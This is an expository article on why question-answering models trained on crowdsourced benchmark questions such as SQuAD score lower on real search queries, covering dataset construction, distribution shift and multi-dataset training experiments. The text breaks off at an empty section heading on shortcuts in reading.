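# Why models trained on formal benchmark questions can do worse on real search queries

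## How benchmark questions and search queries are made

Question-answering models answer a question directly, while traditional search engines return a list of documents. Since about 2016, most of these models have learned from large datasets of questions with known answers, and researchers test them on questions from the same datasets that were not used in training. Paid workers wrote many of these benchmark questions carefully, in full sentences, with a text in front of them. Queries typed into a search engine are short, often aren't full sentences, and may contain typos and abbreviations. A model that does well on benchmark questions can do worse on search queries, but because the two differ in several ways, we can't identify the cause from the lower score alone.

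### Reading comprehension and its scores

Most of the early experiments on this problem use reading comprehension, a task in which the model receives a passage and a question and has to answer from the passage. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, define the task as learning a function *a = f(c, q)* from examples, where *c* is the passage, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer.

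The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a widely used dataset of this kind. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with a Wikipedia passage that defines precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity" and then lists its main forms. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" To answer it, a reader finds "falls under gravity", recognises that "under" introduces a cause here and not a place, and returns "gravity". That answer is a span, meaning a stretch of words copied from the passage. Another question asks for a main form of precipitation "besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail". The answer is "graupel", and it is hard to imagine anyone wording the question that way without seeing the list.

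Researchers grade such answers with two scores. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model returns "monsoon trough". EM is 0. For F1, dropping "the" leaves four words in the reference and two in the model's answer. Both of the model's words occur in the reference, so its precision is 2/2 = 1. It found two of the reference's four words, so its recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 combines the two:

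F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. F1 measures word overlap, not meaning. The answer "formation of the monsoon trough" would be wrong, but it shares three of its four words with the reference and scores 0.75, more than the acceptable short answer.

The monsoon example comes from human answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of other workers, humans reached 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the test questions. Most mismatches came from an inessential phrase that one person included and another left out. A difference of a few EM points between two datasets may therefore reflect only different habits about where an answer ends. Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022) dropped EM for this reason in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, when they moved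 models from one dataset to another.

### Four datasets

To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 ranked highest by English Wikipedia's internal links, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. They then hired workers in the United States and Canada through an online job market. Workers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions on it and highlight the answers. The instructions encouraged hard questions in the workers' own words, and the page blocked copying and pasting from the paragraph. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues observe in *Natural Questions* that workers still borrowed its wording. The method yielded 107,785 questions, all supposed to be answerable from the paragraph.

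For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) had workers write questions after seeing only the headline and summary points of a CNN news article, and rejected questions that shared many words with the summary. A second group of workers read the full article and highlighted an answer or marked that the article held none. Where these workers disagreed, a third group chose among their answers. NewsQA has 119,633 questions on 12,744 articles, and the workers agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer.

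In one respect, NewsQA is less like search than SQuAD's precipitation question, even though NewsQA was designed to collect questions prompted by curiosity, as a search might be. The NewsQA question "When were the findings published?" makes sense only beside its article. Nobody would type it into a search box, because it doesn't identify the findings.

The queries in the other two datasets were heavily selected, but they came from real users, so researchers often treat these datasets as the realistic alternative.

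Microsoft's MS MARCO consists of queries to its search engine, Bing, and the later releases contain 1,010,916 of them. In *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) used a classifier trained on human-labelled examples to discard queries in which the user was not looking for a specific answer, such as those meant only to reach a website. Bing then found about ten passages for each remaining query, and human editors wrote an answer from them or marked the query as unanswerable. Some answers went through a second edit. For the query "tablespoon in cup", this edit expanded "16" into a full sentence stating that a cup holds 16 tablespoons.

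That classifier selects queries by purpose and doesn't change their wording, so typos remain. Bajaj and colleagues sorted the selected queries by the question word they contain. They found "what" in 34.96% and "how" in 16.8%, but labelled 27.83% "Other" because they fit neither a question-word category nor the yes/no category. They explain that a question like "what is the age of barack obama" may appear in the data as "barack obama age".

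Google's Natural Questions has a much stricter filter, based on the form of the query. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries of eight words or more that multiple users had issued within a short period. A query also had to fit one of five patterns. Two require an opening "who", "when" or "where" followed by particular kinds of verb. The other three can admit queries with no question word if they contain, for example, several named things together with a verb or adjective, or a noun phrase that names a category. The dataset therefore includes both "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s" and "american comedian on have i got news for you". The patterns let most long questions through, except those that begin "how to".

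Queries that matched the patterns also needed a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results. An annotator then judged the question without seeing that page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, asked for an opinion or rested on a clearly false assumption. If the question passed, the annotator looked on the page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and for a short answer within it. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of all examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also kept the examples without answers, because they considered deciding whether to answer part of the task.

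Natural Questions justifies its minimum query length by arguing that longer queries are more complex and so make a harder test. That is a fair reason, but the limit means the dataset samples the Google queries that most resemble written English.

### What people type into search engines

A minimum of eight words excludes nearly all ordinary keyword queries, and probably at least half of those worded as questions. Barr, Jones and Regelson's *The Linguistic Structure of English Web-Search Queries* (2008) cites a 2002 study that put the average query at 2.8 words. Pang and Kumar's *Search in the Lost Sense of "Query"* (2011) found that the average was still under three in Yahoo's logs from December 2009 to November 2010. Queries that seek an answer are longer. White, Richardson and Yih's *Questions vs. Queries in Informational Search Tasks* found that, in US logs from November 2011 to January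 2013, such queries averaged 3.80 words in keyword form and 7.39 when worded as questions.

The second big difference between search queries and benchmark questions is grammatical form. Barr and colleagues labelled 222 Yahoo queries from August 2006 by hand. Noun phrases such as "free mp3s" made up 69.8%, and what the researchers call word salad ("mp3s free") made up another 8.1%. Only one query was a question. The sample is too small to give a precise share of questions, but much larger logs also show that the share is low. Pang and Kumar found that 1.8% of Yahoo's traffic was in question form in 2009–2010, with the share rising slowly over the year, and White and colleagues found 3.2% in 2011–2013.

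People who have a question in mind often type keywords instead. White and colleagues had judges read 1,000 search sessions and decide what each person wanted. In 10.3% of them, the person wanted something specific that could have been expressed as a question. Comparing this with the 3.2% worded as questions shows that people with a question typed keywords about 70% of the time. The 10.3% is rough because the judges agreed with one another only fairly well, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a sizeable amount.

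Besides lacking a question word, keyword queries contain fewer function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "is". Pang and Kumar compared Yahoo queries that had led people to the same set of web pages. Function words made up 12.9% of the words in queries without question form and 39.0% in queries with it, not counting the opening question word. In the Brown corpus, a standard collection of edited English, the share was 47.1%.

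Search queries also rarely contain capital letters. Only 16.8% of 290,122 Yahoo queries from August 2006 had any, and Barr and colleagues show how much this can affect a model. They took a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on Wall Street Journal text, and ran it on search queries. It labelled 48.2% of the words correctly, well below the roughly 65% that comes from giving every word its most common label. When they capitalised the proper nouns, as a newspaper would, the same program reached 89.4%. Part of that gain arose because only proper nouns were capitalised, so the capitals revealed which words they were. When they instead retrained the program on hand-labelled queries, all in lower case, it reached 69.7%. Labelling words is simpler than answering questions, but experiments on questions also need to change one property of the text at a time and measure the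 effect on the score.

The figures on misspelled queries are round numbers from Google. Google (2020) reported that one in ten queries each day is misspelled. It later distinguished typing errors from not knowing the spelling. People who can spell "YouTube" have typed it in over 10,000 wrong ways, while people who look up "gobbledygook" are often guessing. Google also says that many misspelled queries occur only once. Natural Questions kept only queries that several users had issued, so its filter must have removed many misspellings, though it was not designed to. Barr and colleagues ran a spelling corrector before they analysed grammar, so their noun phrases contain fewer misspellings than what people typed.

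All these habits formed around search engines that matched keywords, and they are changing. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the average search in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, is three times as long as a traditional query, based on US data from April 2025 to May 2026. The figure is a ratio, but if traditional queries still averaged about three words, an AI Mode search would average about nine, roughly the length of a typical question in Natural Questions. Short queries have also grown in AI Mode, so longer searches have not replaced them.

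### Distribution shift and its parts

Researchers call a difference between the data that trained a model and the data it meets in use a distribution shift. The term becomes more useful once it is split up. An example in any of these datasets consists of a question *q*, a passage *c* and an answer *a*, and the probability of drawing that example is a product of three parts:

p(q, c, a) = p(q) × p(c | q) × p(a | q, c)

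The first part is how likely people are to ask this question in these words. The second is how likely this passage is to accompany the question. The third is how likely this answer is to count as correct, given the question and the passage. Any of the three can change between training and use while the others stay the same.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe their own data in nearly this way. They draw a question, take the highest-ranked Wikipedia page if one appears in the top five results, and draw an answer by showing both to a random annotator. SQuAD's question writers worked in the opposite order, starting with a passage and writing a question to fit it. The formula still holds for SQuAD, because any joint probability can be factored this way, but the second part now also reflects how the question was written, including any words the writer took from the passage while able to see the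 answer.

In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 datasets to a single format and measured average question length in tokens, which here are roughly words. The comparison of the four datasets below includes these lengths.

| Part | SQuAD | NewsQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, p(q) | Workers' questions, 11 tokens on average | Workers' questions, 8 tokens on average | Bing queries, typos included, over a quarter outside the question-word categories | Google queries of at least eight words, 9 tokens on average |
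| Passage given question, p(c \| q) | The Wikipedia paragraph on the writer's screen | The news article behind the headline the writer saw | About ten web passages that Bing found | A Wikipedia page from Google's top five results |
| Answer given both, p(a \| q, c) | Shortest span that answers | Span, or none | Text that an editor composed, or none | Long answer, with a short span or yes/no where possible, or none |

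Moving from SQuAD to Natural Questions thus changes all three parts, although both datasets draw their passages from Wikipedia. Some of the differences shrink when researchers put the datasets into a common format. Fisch and colleagues kept only the Natural Questions examples that have a short answer, used the long answer as the passage, and removed unanswerable questions from NewsQA. This makes the comparison of questions cleaner, but it also removes a difficulty found in real queries. Many of them rest on false assumptions or are too ambiguous for a concise answer, as Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019) point out in *Natural Questions*, the blog post that announced the dataset.

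Dua and colleagues use a coarser division. They treat the question and passage together as the input *x* and the answer as the output *y*, with subscripts *s* for the training data and *t* for the new data. They call the difference covariate shift if p<sub>s</sub>(x) ≠ p<sub>t</sub>(x) but p(y | x) stays the same, label shift if p(x) stays the same but p<sub>s</sub>(y | x) ≠ p<sub>t</sub>(y | x), and full shift if both differ. To classify a new dataset, they gave 100 of its labelled examples to models trained mainly on Natural Questions. They checked whether the search model still favoured the right passage more than a uniform guess would, and made a similar comparison for the model that reads the passage and answers.

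Dua and colleagues classified NewsQA as full shift and SearchQA, which consists of clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as no shift. The SearchQA result is surprising because the clues are statements and look nothing like a Google query. The answering model had been trained on some fill-in-the-blank statements, which may have helped, and Dua and colleagues call the classification quite challenging. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a shift by how the questions look, since what matters is whether the trained model can use what it learned.

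A query's style, length and noise all fall under p(q) and are easy to confuse. Shortening "what is the age of barack obama" to "barack obama age" changes its style from a sentence to keywords and its length from seven words to three, but adds no error. "How old is barack obama" is also shorter than the original but is still a sentence. "What is teh age of barack obama" keeps the original style and length but adds noise, meaning an error that doesn't change the intended meaning. A query's source doesn't determine its length, since the NewsQA questions, which paid workers wrote, are shorter on average than the search queries in Natural Questions. Abbreviations are a matter of style. One MS MARCO query, for example, is about qualifying for "osap", Ontario's student aid programme, and the abbreviation is not an error. A conjecture that both typos and abbreviations cause poor transfer from one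 dataset to another therefore combines two separate possible causes, and a spelling corrector could help only with the typos.

The boundaries between the three parts also depend on the system. In reading comprehension, the passage is fixed in advance, so a typo changes only the question. When a search engine has to find the passage first, the same typo can also change which passages it retrieves, and the model may then fail on a query it would have answered correctly given the right passage.

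## Mixing Bing queries into training on formal questions

In *Multi-Task Learning for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested whether adding other datasets to a model's training would raise its SQuAD score. Adding MS MARCO's Bing queries raised the score only about half as much as adding NewsQA's formal questions. Xu and colleagues suggested that typos and abbreviations were part of the reason, but they didn't test this.

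Xu and colleagues mainly tested whether training on Bing queries helps a model answer formal questions. The usual problem in search is the reverse, where a model trained on formal questions has to answer queries. We can't use their main result to estimate how much worse a model trained on SQuAD would do on Bing queries, because a dataset can be poor training data for SQuAD without being hard for such a model.

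### The model and its training data

Xu and colleagues started from SAN, a reading comprehension model that Liu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Stochastic Answer Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017). SAN turns each word of the question and passage into a vector. It also flags every passage word that matches a question word exactly, in lower case or in dictionary form. Later layers compare the passage with the question and estimate the probability that each passage word is the first word of the answer and the probability that it is the last. SAN makes this prediction five times, revising its internal state in between, and averages the results.

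Typos could plausibly hurt the model's performance through the flags. If someone types "thoracic cavtiy", the word "cavity" in the passage gets no flag, and the model loses a strong clue about where the answer is.

To train SAN on several datasets together, Xu and colleagues added gates between its layers so the model could weight its internal features differently for each example. A feature that detects people's names, for instance, is more useful for some datasets than for others. They also tried giving each dataset its own answer module, the part that picks the start and end of the answer. This made little difference, and they kept whichever version worked better in each experiment.

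The three datasets are similar in size, with 87,599 training questions in SQuAD, 92,549 in NewsQA and 78,905 in the version of MS MARCO that Xu and colleagues used. Their answers differ much more in length, averaging 3.5 tokens in SQuAD, 4.5 in NewsQA and 16.4 in MS MARCO, where editors wrote the answers themselves.

SAN can only copy a span, so Xu and colleagues had to convert MS MARCO. For each query, they searched all its passages for the span most similar to the editor's answer and trained the model to return that span. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They dropped a query from training if its best span scored below 0.5 out of 1. Liu and colleagues had used the same conversion and found that the best spans would score 93.82 out of 100 on the development queries, a set held back from training. The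 conversion therefore loses little of the editors' wording, but it also keeps their long answers.

### Results on SQuAD

The scores below are exact match (EM) and F1 on SQuAD's development questions. Xu and colleagues ran every condition with and without ELMo, a pretrained language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context.

| Training data | Without ELMo (EM / F1) | With ELMo (EM / F1) |
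|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.84 / 84.54 | 80.04 / 86.54 |
| SQuAD and NewsQA | 78.60 / 85.87 | 81.36 / 87.71 |
| SQuAD and MS MARCO | 77.79 / 85.23 | 80.37 / 87.17 |
| All three | 78.72 / 86.10 | 81.58 / 88.19 |

Without ELMo, adding NewsQA to training raised EM by 1.76 points and F1 by 1.33, while adding MS MARCO's search queries raised them by only 0.95 and 0.69. Xu and colleagues conjecture that MS MARCO helped less "due to its differences in both the question and answer style". For example, its queries are "short and may have typos or abbreviations", while the questions in SQuAD and NewsQA are more formal. Typos are therefore only one part of the proposed explanation, along with short queries, abbreviations and differences in answer style.

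The difference between NewsQA and MS MARCO, 0.81 points of EM and 0.64 of F1, is probably not due to chance. A model's score depends a little on the random numbers that set its starting state. Liu and colleagues trained SAN on SQuAD ten times with different random numbers and found standard deviations of 0.142 for EM and 0.126 for F1. If the models trained on several datasets vary by the same amount, the gap is about four times the typical difference between two runs.

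The benefit of adding MS MARCO to a model already trained on NewsQA is much less certain. Without ELMo, the gain is 0.12 points of EM and 0.23 of F1, which is close to random variation. With ELMo, it is 0.22 points of EM and 0.48 of F1.

These effects are all small compared with the gains from better pretraining. ELMo alone raised SAN's EM by 3.2 points. BERT, a much larger pretrained model also from 2018, reached 84.2 EM and 91.1 F1, higher than any score in the table. Xu and colleagues left combining BERT with several datasets to future work.

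### Results on Bing queries

Xu and colleagues also scored their models on MS MARCO, a more direct test of whether training on formal questions helps with search queries. They used ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 as metrics. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, with a penalty for answers that are too short.

Adding formal questions to the training data also improved results on search queries, by about one point of ROUGE-L. Training on MS MARCO alone gave 34.13 BLEU-1 and 42.65 ROUGE-L. Adding SQuAD raised these scores to 34.29 and 43.47, and adding both SQuAD and NewsQA raised them to 36.99 and 43.64. With ELMo, adding both datasets raised the scores from 34.57 and 42.88 to 37.12 and 44.12. We can't compare this gain with the F1 gain on formal questions from adding search queries, because ROUGE-L and F1 measure different things.

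Every model in this comparison had also trained on MS MARCO, so the experiment measures the effect of adding formal questions to training on search queries. It doesn't measure how much worse a model does on search queries when it has trained only on formal questions. That would require training a model on SQuAD or NewsQA and testing it on MS MARCO without further training.

The starting point was also weak. Liu and colleagues had reported 43.85 BLEU and 46.14 ROUGE-L for the original SAN, higher than even the best of the new models based on it. Xu and colleagues say this is probably because they left out common techniques, such as handling yes/no questions separately and ranking answers across passages. *Multi-Passage Machine Reading Comprehension with Cross-Passage Answer Verification* (2018) reports that about 8% of MS MARCO answers are yes or no, and that a model that copies spans usually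 can't give them. But the system Liu and colleagues describe also only copies spans, so yes/no questions don't explain its higher scores.

Another source of error is choosing the passage, a step that SQuAD doesn't have and that has little to do with how a model reads a query. SAN proposes one answer from each of a query's passages. Both groups multiplied each answer's score by its passage's relevance score, which came from a separate ranking model, and returned the answer with the highest product. The ranking model that Liu and colleagues used put a correct passage first for only 37.1% of the development queries.

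### Three ways to mix the data

The results on SQuAD also depend on how the researchers combined the datasets. Xu and colleagues compared three recipes of their own.

Simple mixing splits every dataset into batches of 32 examples, shuffles all the batches together and trains the model on each batch once per pass. The model is scored on the development questions after each pass, and the best version is kept. The drawback is that the target dataset can become a minority of the training data. If all three datasets are included in full, SQuAD supplies only 34% of the examples, and the model may adapt to the other 66%.

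The mixture ratio, α, limits the outside data. Each pass uses all *N* batches of SQuAD plus a new random selection of α × *N* batches from the other datasets. SQuAD has about 2,738 batches, so with α = 0.4 a pass includes about 1,095 outside batches, and SQuAD makes up 71% of the batches.

Sample re-weighting keeps all the outside examples but counts some more than others. Xu and colleagues describe it in the version of their paper published in 2019, *Multi-task Learning with Sample Re-weighting for Machine Reading Comprehension*. The technique adapts a method that Moore and Lewis (2010) proposed in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data* for selecting useful sentences from a large general collection. Their method is still in use, and *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) includes it among three ways to select training examples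 that resemble a target set of regulations.

The method needs two language models, which here are programs that estimate how probable each word of a question is. One learns from SQuAD's questions and the other from the questions of the outside dataset. For a question *Q* with *m* words, the cross-entropy under model *C* is

H<sub>C</sub>(Q) = −(1/m) × Σ log p<sub>C</sub>(w)

where the sum runs over the words *w* of the question. A low value means that the model finds the question easy to predict, so the question resembles the data that the model learned from. Answers are too short for a language model to be of much use, so Xu and colleagues used only their length:

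H<sub>C</sub>(A) = −log f<sub>C</sub>(length of A)

Here f<sub>C</sub> is the share of answers in dataset *C* that have this length. They rescaled all these values to lie between 0 and 1, marked below with a prime, and combined them into a cross-entropy difference. The subscript 1 stands for SQuAD and *k* for the outside dataset:

CED(Q, A) = [H′<sub>1</sub>(Q) − H′<sub>k</sub>(Q)] + [H′<sub>1</sub>(A) − H′<sub>k</sub>(A)]

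A low CED means that an example looks like SQuAD and unlike a typical example from its own dataset. Moore and Lewis's method sorts sentences by this kind of difference and keeps the best *n*. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (2019) explains that finding a good *n* usually means training systems on subsets of increasing size. Xu and colleagues avoided that search by turning CED into a weight between 0 and 1, with the lowest CED getting the highest weight. During training, they multiplied each outside example's error by its weight. SQuAD examples always have weight 1, so an outside example with weight 0.2 counts one fifth as much.

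The calculation below uses two examples that Xu and colleagues discuss. The first is the Bing query "thoracic cavity definition", whose answer is a long phrase beginning "is the chamber of the human body". The second is the NewsQA question "Where is the drought hitting?", whose answer is "Argentina". All the probabilities are invented, the logarithms are base 10, and the rescaling to primed values is left out to keep the arithmetic short.

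Suppose the SQuAD model gives the three words of the query probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.0001, while the MS MARCO model, which has seen many queries ending in "definition", gives them 0.001, 0.1 and 0.01. Then

H<sub>SQuAD</sub>(Q) = (3 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 3

H<sub>MARCO</sub>(Q) = (3 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 2

and the question part of the difference is 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose also that answers of this length make up 0.1% of SQuAD's answers and 1% of MS MARCO's. The answer part is then 3 − 2 = 1, and CED is 1 + 1 = 2.

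For the drought question, suppose the SQuAD model gives the five words probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.001 and 0.001, and the NewsQA model gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01. The cross-entropies are 9/5 = 1.8 and 7/5 = 1.4, a difference of 0.4. If one-word answers are equally common in both datasets, the answer part is 0 and CED is 0.4.

Finally, suppose that CED runs from −1 to 3 over all the outside examples. The weights are then

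thoracic cavity definition: (3 − 2) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.25

Where is the drought hitting?: (3 − 0.4) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.65

The real weights are 0.265 for the query and 0.824 for the NewsQA question.

### How much the recipe matters

Xu and colleagues compared the recipes on SQuAD without ELMo. They also included loss uncertainty, an existing method that weights each dataset based on the model's uncertainty about it.

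| Recipe | SQuAD and MS MARCO (EM / F1) | All three (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mixing | 77.1 / 84.6 | 77.6 / 85.2 |
| Loss uncertainty | 77.3 / 84.7 | 78.2 / 85.6 |
| Mixture ratio | 77.8 / 85.2 | 78.4 / 85.7 |
| Sample re-weighting | 77.9 / 85.3 | 78.8 / 86.0 |

With simple mixing, MS MARCO hardly helped. The model trained on SQuAD alone had scored 76.84 EM and 84.54 F1, and the queries added about 0.3 points of EM and less than 0.1 of F1. A better recipe then raised the scores by another 0.8 and 0.7 with the same two datasets, which is as large as the gap between NewsQA and MS MARCO that the conjecture is supposed to explain. Both of those models used a mixture ratio, so the gap isn't due to a difference in recipe, but it does depend on how well the researchers tuned the ratio for each dataset.

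Performance was quite sensitive to the mixing ratio. With all three datasets, the best value was α = 0.4, and moving to either 0.2 or 0.5 lowered the score by about half a point. Finding the best value requires retraining the model for each candidate. Sample re-weighting did slightly better, and its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need this search.

With the mixture ratio, MS MARCO also added little when NewsQA was already included. Training on all three datasets gave 78.4 and 85.7, slightly below the 78.60 and 85.87 from SQuAD and NewsQA alone. The three-dataset model scored higher only with re-weighting.

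### Question style or answer style

The weights contain separate scores for questions and answers, which allows a rough check on the conjecture. Xu and colleagues report both, rescaled so that a higher score means more similar to SQuAD.

| Examples | Question score | Answer score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA, average | 0.593 | 0.895 | 0.710 |
| MS MARCO, average | 0.550 | 0.669 | 0.587 |
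| MS MARCO queries starting with "when" or "who", average | 0.605 | 0.761 | 0.662 |
| "Where is the drought hitting?" | 0.732 | 0.951 | 0.824 |
| "thoracic cavity definition" | 0.332 | 0.240 | 0.265 |

On average, the two datasets are close on questions (0.593 and 0.550) but far apart on answers (0.895 and 0.669). This suggests that MS MARCO differs from SQuAD more in the length of its answers than in the style of its queries.

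The question and answer scores are on different scales, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but the weights can be used to convert them. Every rescaling step is linear, so the weight is a multiple of the question score plus a multiple of the answer score plus a constant. Fitting this formula to the three averages in the table gives multiples of about 0.67 and 0.42, and the formula also reproduces the weights of the two single examples to within 0.003. The question scores then account for 0.67 × 0.043 ≈ 0.03 of the difference in average weight between NewsQA and MS MARCO, and the answer scores for 0.42 × 0.226 ≈ 0.09. So about three quarters of the difference comes from answer length.

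The queries that start with "when" or "who" support the same conclusion. Their question score is slightly higher than NewsQA's, so by this measure they are at least as similar to SQuAD's questions as the ones paid workers wrote for NewsQA are. Their answer score is still well below NewsQA's. They are a small part of MS MARCO, though. Bajaj and colleagues found "when" in 2.71% of its queries and "who" in 3.33%.

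Query style matters for some individual queries. The query "thoracic cavity definition" has a much lower question score than the drought question, and by the same conversion this explains nearly half the difference between their weights. It scores low because it is a string of keywords, though it contains no typos or abbreviations.

The question scores could hardly have detected typos, because the language models keep only the 10,000 most frequent words and replace every other word with a single placeholder. If "thoracic" is not among the 10,000, both "thoracic" and "thoracci" become that placeholder. Misspelling a common word does change the score, but a correctly spelled rare word in the same place would change it in the same way. An average question score therefore mixes the effects of typos with those of technical terms and unusual names.

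A more basic problem with using the weights as evidence is that they measure resemblance to SQuAD, which isn't the same as usefulness. Axelrod makes this criticism of Moore and Lewis's method in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017). The method selects sentences to which the target model assigns high probability, which doesn't guarantee that they cover what the target data contains. A NewsQA question could closely resemble SQuAD and teach the model nothing new.

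In a more direct test, Xu and colleagues measured how the SQuAD score changed when they trained SAN on SQuAD together with Who-did-What, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank sentences made automatically from news articles, in which the answer is always a person. The score rose from 76.8 to 77.6 EM and from 84.5 to 85.1 F1, about as little as with MS MARCO. Edited news text contains few typos, and nobody typed these sentences into a search box, so a dataset's benefit can be this small even when it has none of the features of search queries. With an older model, DrQA, the news dataset NewsQA also helped more than Who-did-What, adding 1.6 points of EM and 1.5 of F1, compared with 0.6 of each. Xu and colleagues didn't try MS MARCO with DrQA.

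Short questions alone are also a doubtful explanation, because NewsQA's questions are shorter than SQuAD's on average, and NewsQA helped the most.

Bad examples may be part of the reason. For *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017) had annotators check 100 questions from each of several datasets for any that were unsolvable or made no sense with their passage. They found 14 in MS MARCO and 27 in Who-did-What, but only 3 in SQuAD and 1 in NewsQA. The two datasets that helped least therefore had the most bad questions. The NewsQA count understates the problem in that dataset, because Sugawara and colleagues had filtered out bad questions beforehand. Xu and colleagues' own filter probably removed some of the worst MS MARCO examples, but any remaining queries that their passages don't answer would still be bad training material, even if they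 were spelled correctly.

Xu and colleagues found that giving each dataset its own answer module didn't change much, which counts against answer style as the main cause. If the model had trouble combining SQuAD's short answers with MS MARCO's long ones, separate modules should have helped noticeably. This isn't decisive, since the shared layers below the answer module are also trained on the long answers. Overall, the evidence still favours answer length over query style, but not conclusively.

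None of the conditions isolates the effect of typos, because replacing NewsQA with MS MARCO also changes the wording of the questions, the kind of passage, the length of the answers and the share of bad examples. To isolate it, Xu and colleagues would have had to train on two copies of MS MARCO, one with the users' original spelling and one with the spelling corrected. Training separately on long and short answers to the same queries would have tested the other half of their conjecture, which concerns answer length.

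## Models trained on formal questions and tested on Google queries, and the reverse

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a model only on the formal questions in SQuAD and tested it on Google queries, a kind of test Xu and colleagues never ran. The model scored 75.6 F1 on SQuAD but 48.7 on Google queries. A model trained on Google queries also did worse on the other dataset, scoring 73.5 on Google queries but 53.5 on SQuAD. If search queries were simply harder or more badly written, this second model should have done well on SQuAD.

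### The loss in both directions

Sen and Saffari fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of the pretrained model BERT-Base on each of five datasets, then tested every copy on all five. Besides SQuAD, Natural Questions and NewsQA, they used TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia enthusiasts, and QuAC, in which one worker questions another about a Wikipedia article. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

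The experiments used only the Natural Questions queries that had a long answer. The model received the long-answer paragraph as its passage and had to find the short answer in it or return nothing.

The F1 scores for three of the datasets were:

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 48.7 | 41.1 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 73.5 | 24.7 |
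| NewsQA | 52.1 | 41.7 | 60.1 |

The SQuAD model scored 48.7 on Google queries, which is 64% of its 75.6 on SQuAD. The Google model scored 53.5 on SQuAD, which is 73% of its 73.5 on Google queries. These percentages depend partly on how hard each test set is, so it is better to compare the two models on the same questions. The SQuAD model was 24.8 points behind the Google model on Google queries, and the Google model was 22.1 points behind the SQuAD model on SQuAD. By this measure, the loss is almost the same in both directions.

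The NewsQA results are another reason not to attribute the drop in scores to search queries as such. Paid workers wrote the NewsQA questions, yet the SQuAD model scored only 68% as high on them as the model trained on NewsQA. This is close to its result on Google queries, where it scored 66% as high as the model trained on those queries. The model trained on Google queries also scored slightly higher on SQuAD than the model trained on NewsQA (53.5 against 52.1).

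Several possible causes of the gap between SQuAD and Google queries can be more or less ruled out. Questions average 10 words in SQuAD and 9 in Natural Questions, so length can't explain much. The passages in both come from Wikipedia and average 120 words in SQuAD and 96 in Natural Questions. Missing capital letters can't matter, because this version of BERT converts all text to lower case. Typos are unlikely to explain the gap, since the filter on Natural Questions probably removed most of them. Because of that filter, the experiment also provides little evidence about misspelled queries or short strings of keywords.

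In the first version of their paper, Sen and Saffari proposed that models transfer well between datasets with similar questions. They used BERT to turn each question into a vector and plotted the vectors on a map, where the questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions overlapped with those of most other datasets. Consistent with this, the SQuAD model had the smallest average loss of the five models, at 17.2 points, followed by the Google model at 20.4. But the SQuAD model's largest loss was on Google queries, so similar questions weren't enough for good transfer. Sen and Saffari left the map out of the final version.

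### Unanswerable questions

The Google model's 53.5 on SQuAD probably overstates how well it could answer questions. Sen and Saffari used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with over 50,000 added questions that the passage doesn't answer. A model gets full marks on such a question for returning nothing. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) used 10,000 of the dataset's 11,873 development questions, and 5,010 of those were unanswerable. A program that never answered would therefore score about 50 F1, close to the scores of the models trained on Google queries (53.5), NewsQA (52.1) and TriviaQA (49.8).

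Those models may have returned nothing every time, or they may have answered many questions correctly and also answered many that they should have left alone. We can't tell which, because Sen and Saffari don't split the cross-dataset scores into answerable and unanswerable questions. Either way, we shouldn't read the 73% as the share of reading ability that carried over.

The two datasets also differ in why a model should return no answer. Workers wrote SQuAD's unanswerable questions to look answerable. In the Google data, these are questions for which an annotator found a relevant paragraph but no short answer in it. A model can learn clues from one kind of question that are useless for the other.

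Negation is one such clue. In SQuAD's training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, compared with 37% in Natural Questions. Sen and Saffari negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and checked how often the models still gave the original answer. The SQuAD model did so less than 3% of the time, while the Natural Questions model kept 94% of its original score. The SQuAD model probably did better only because it had learned that negated questions tend to have no answer.

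### Shortcuts in reading

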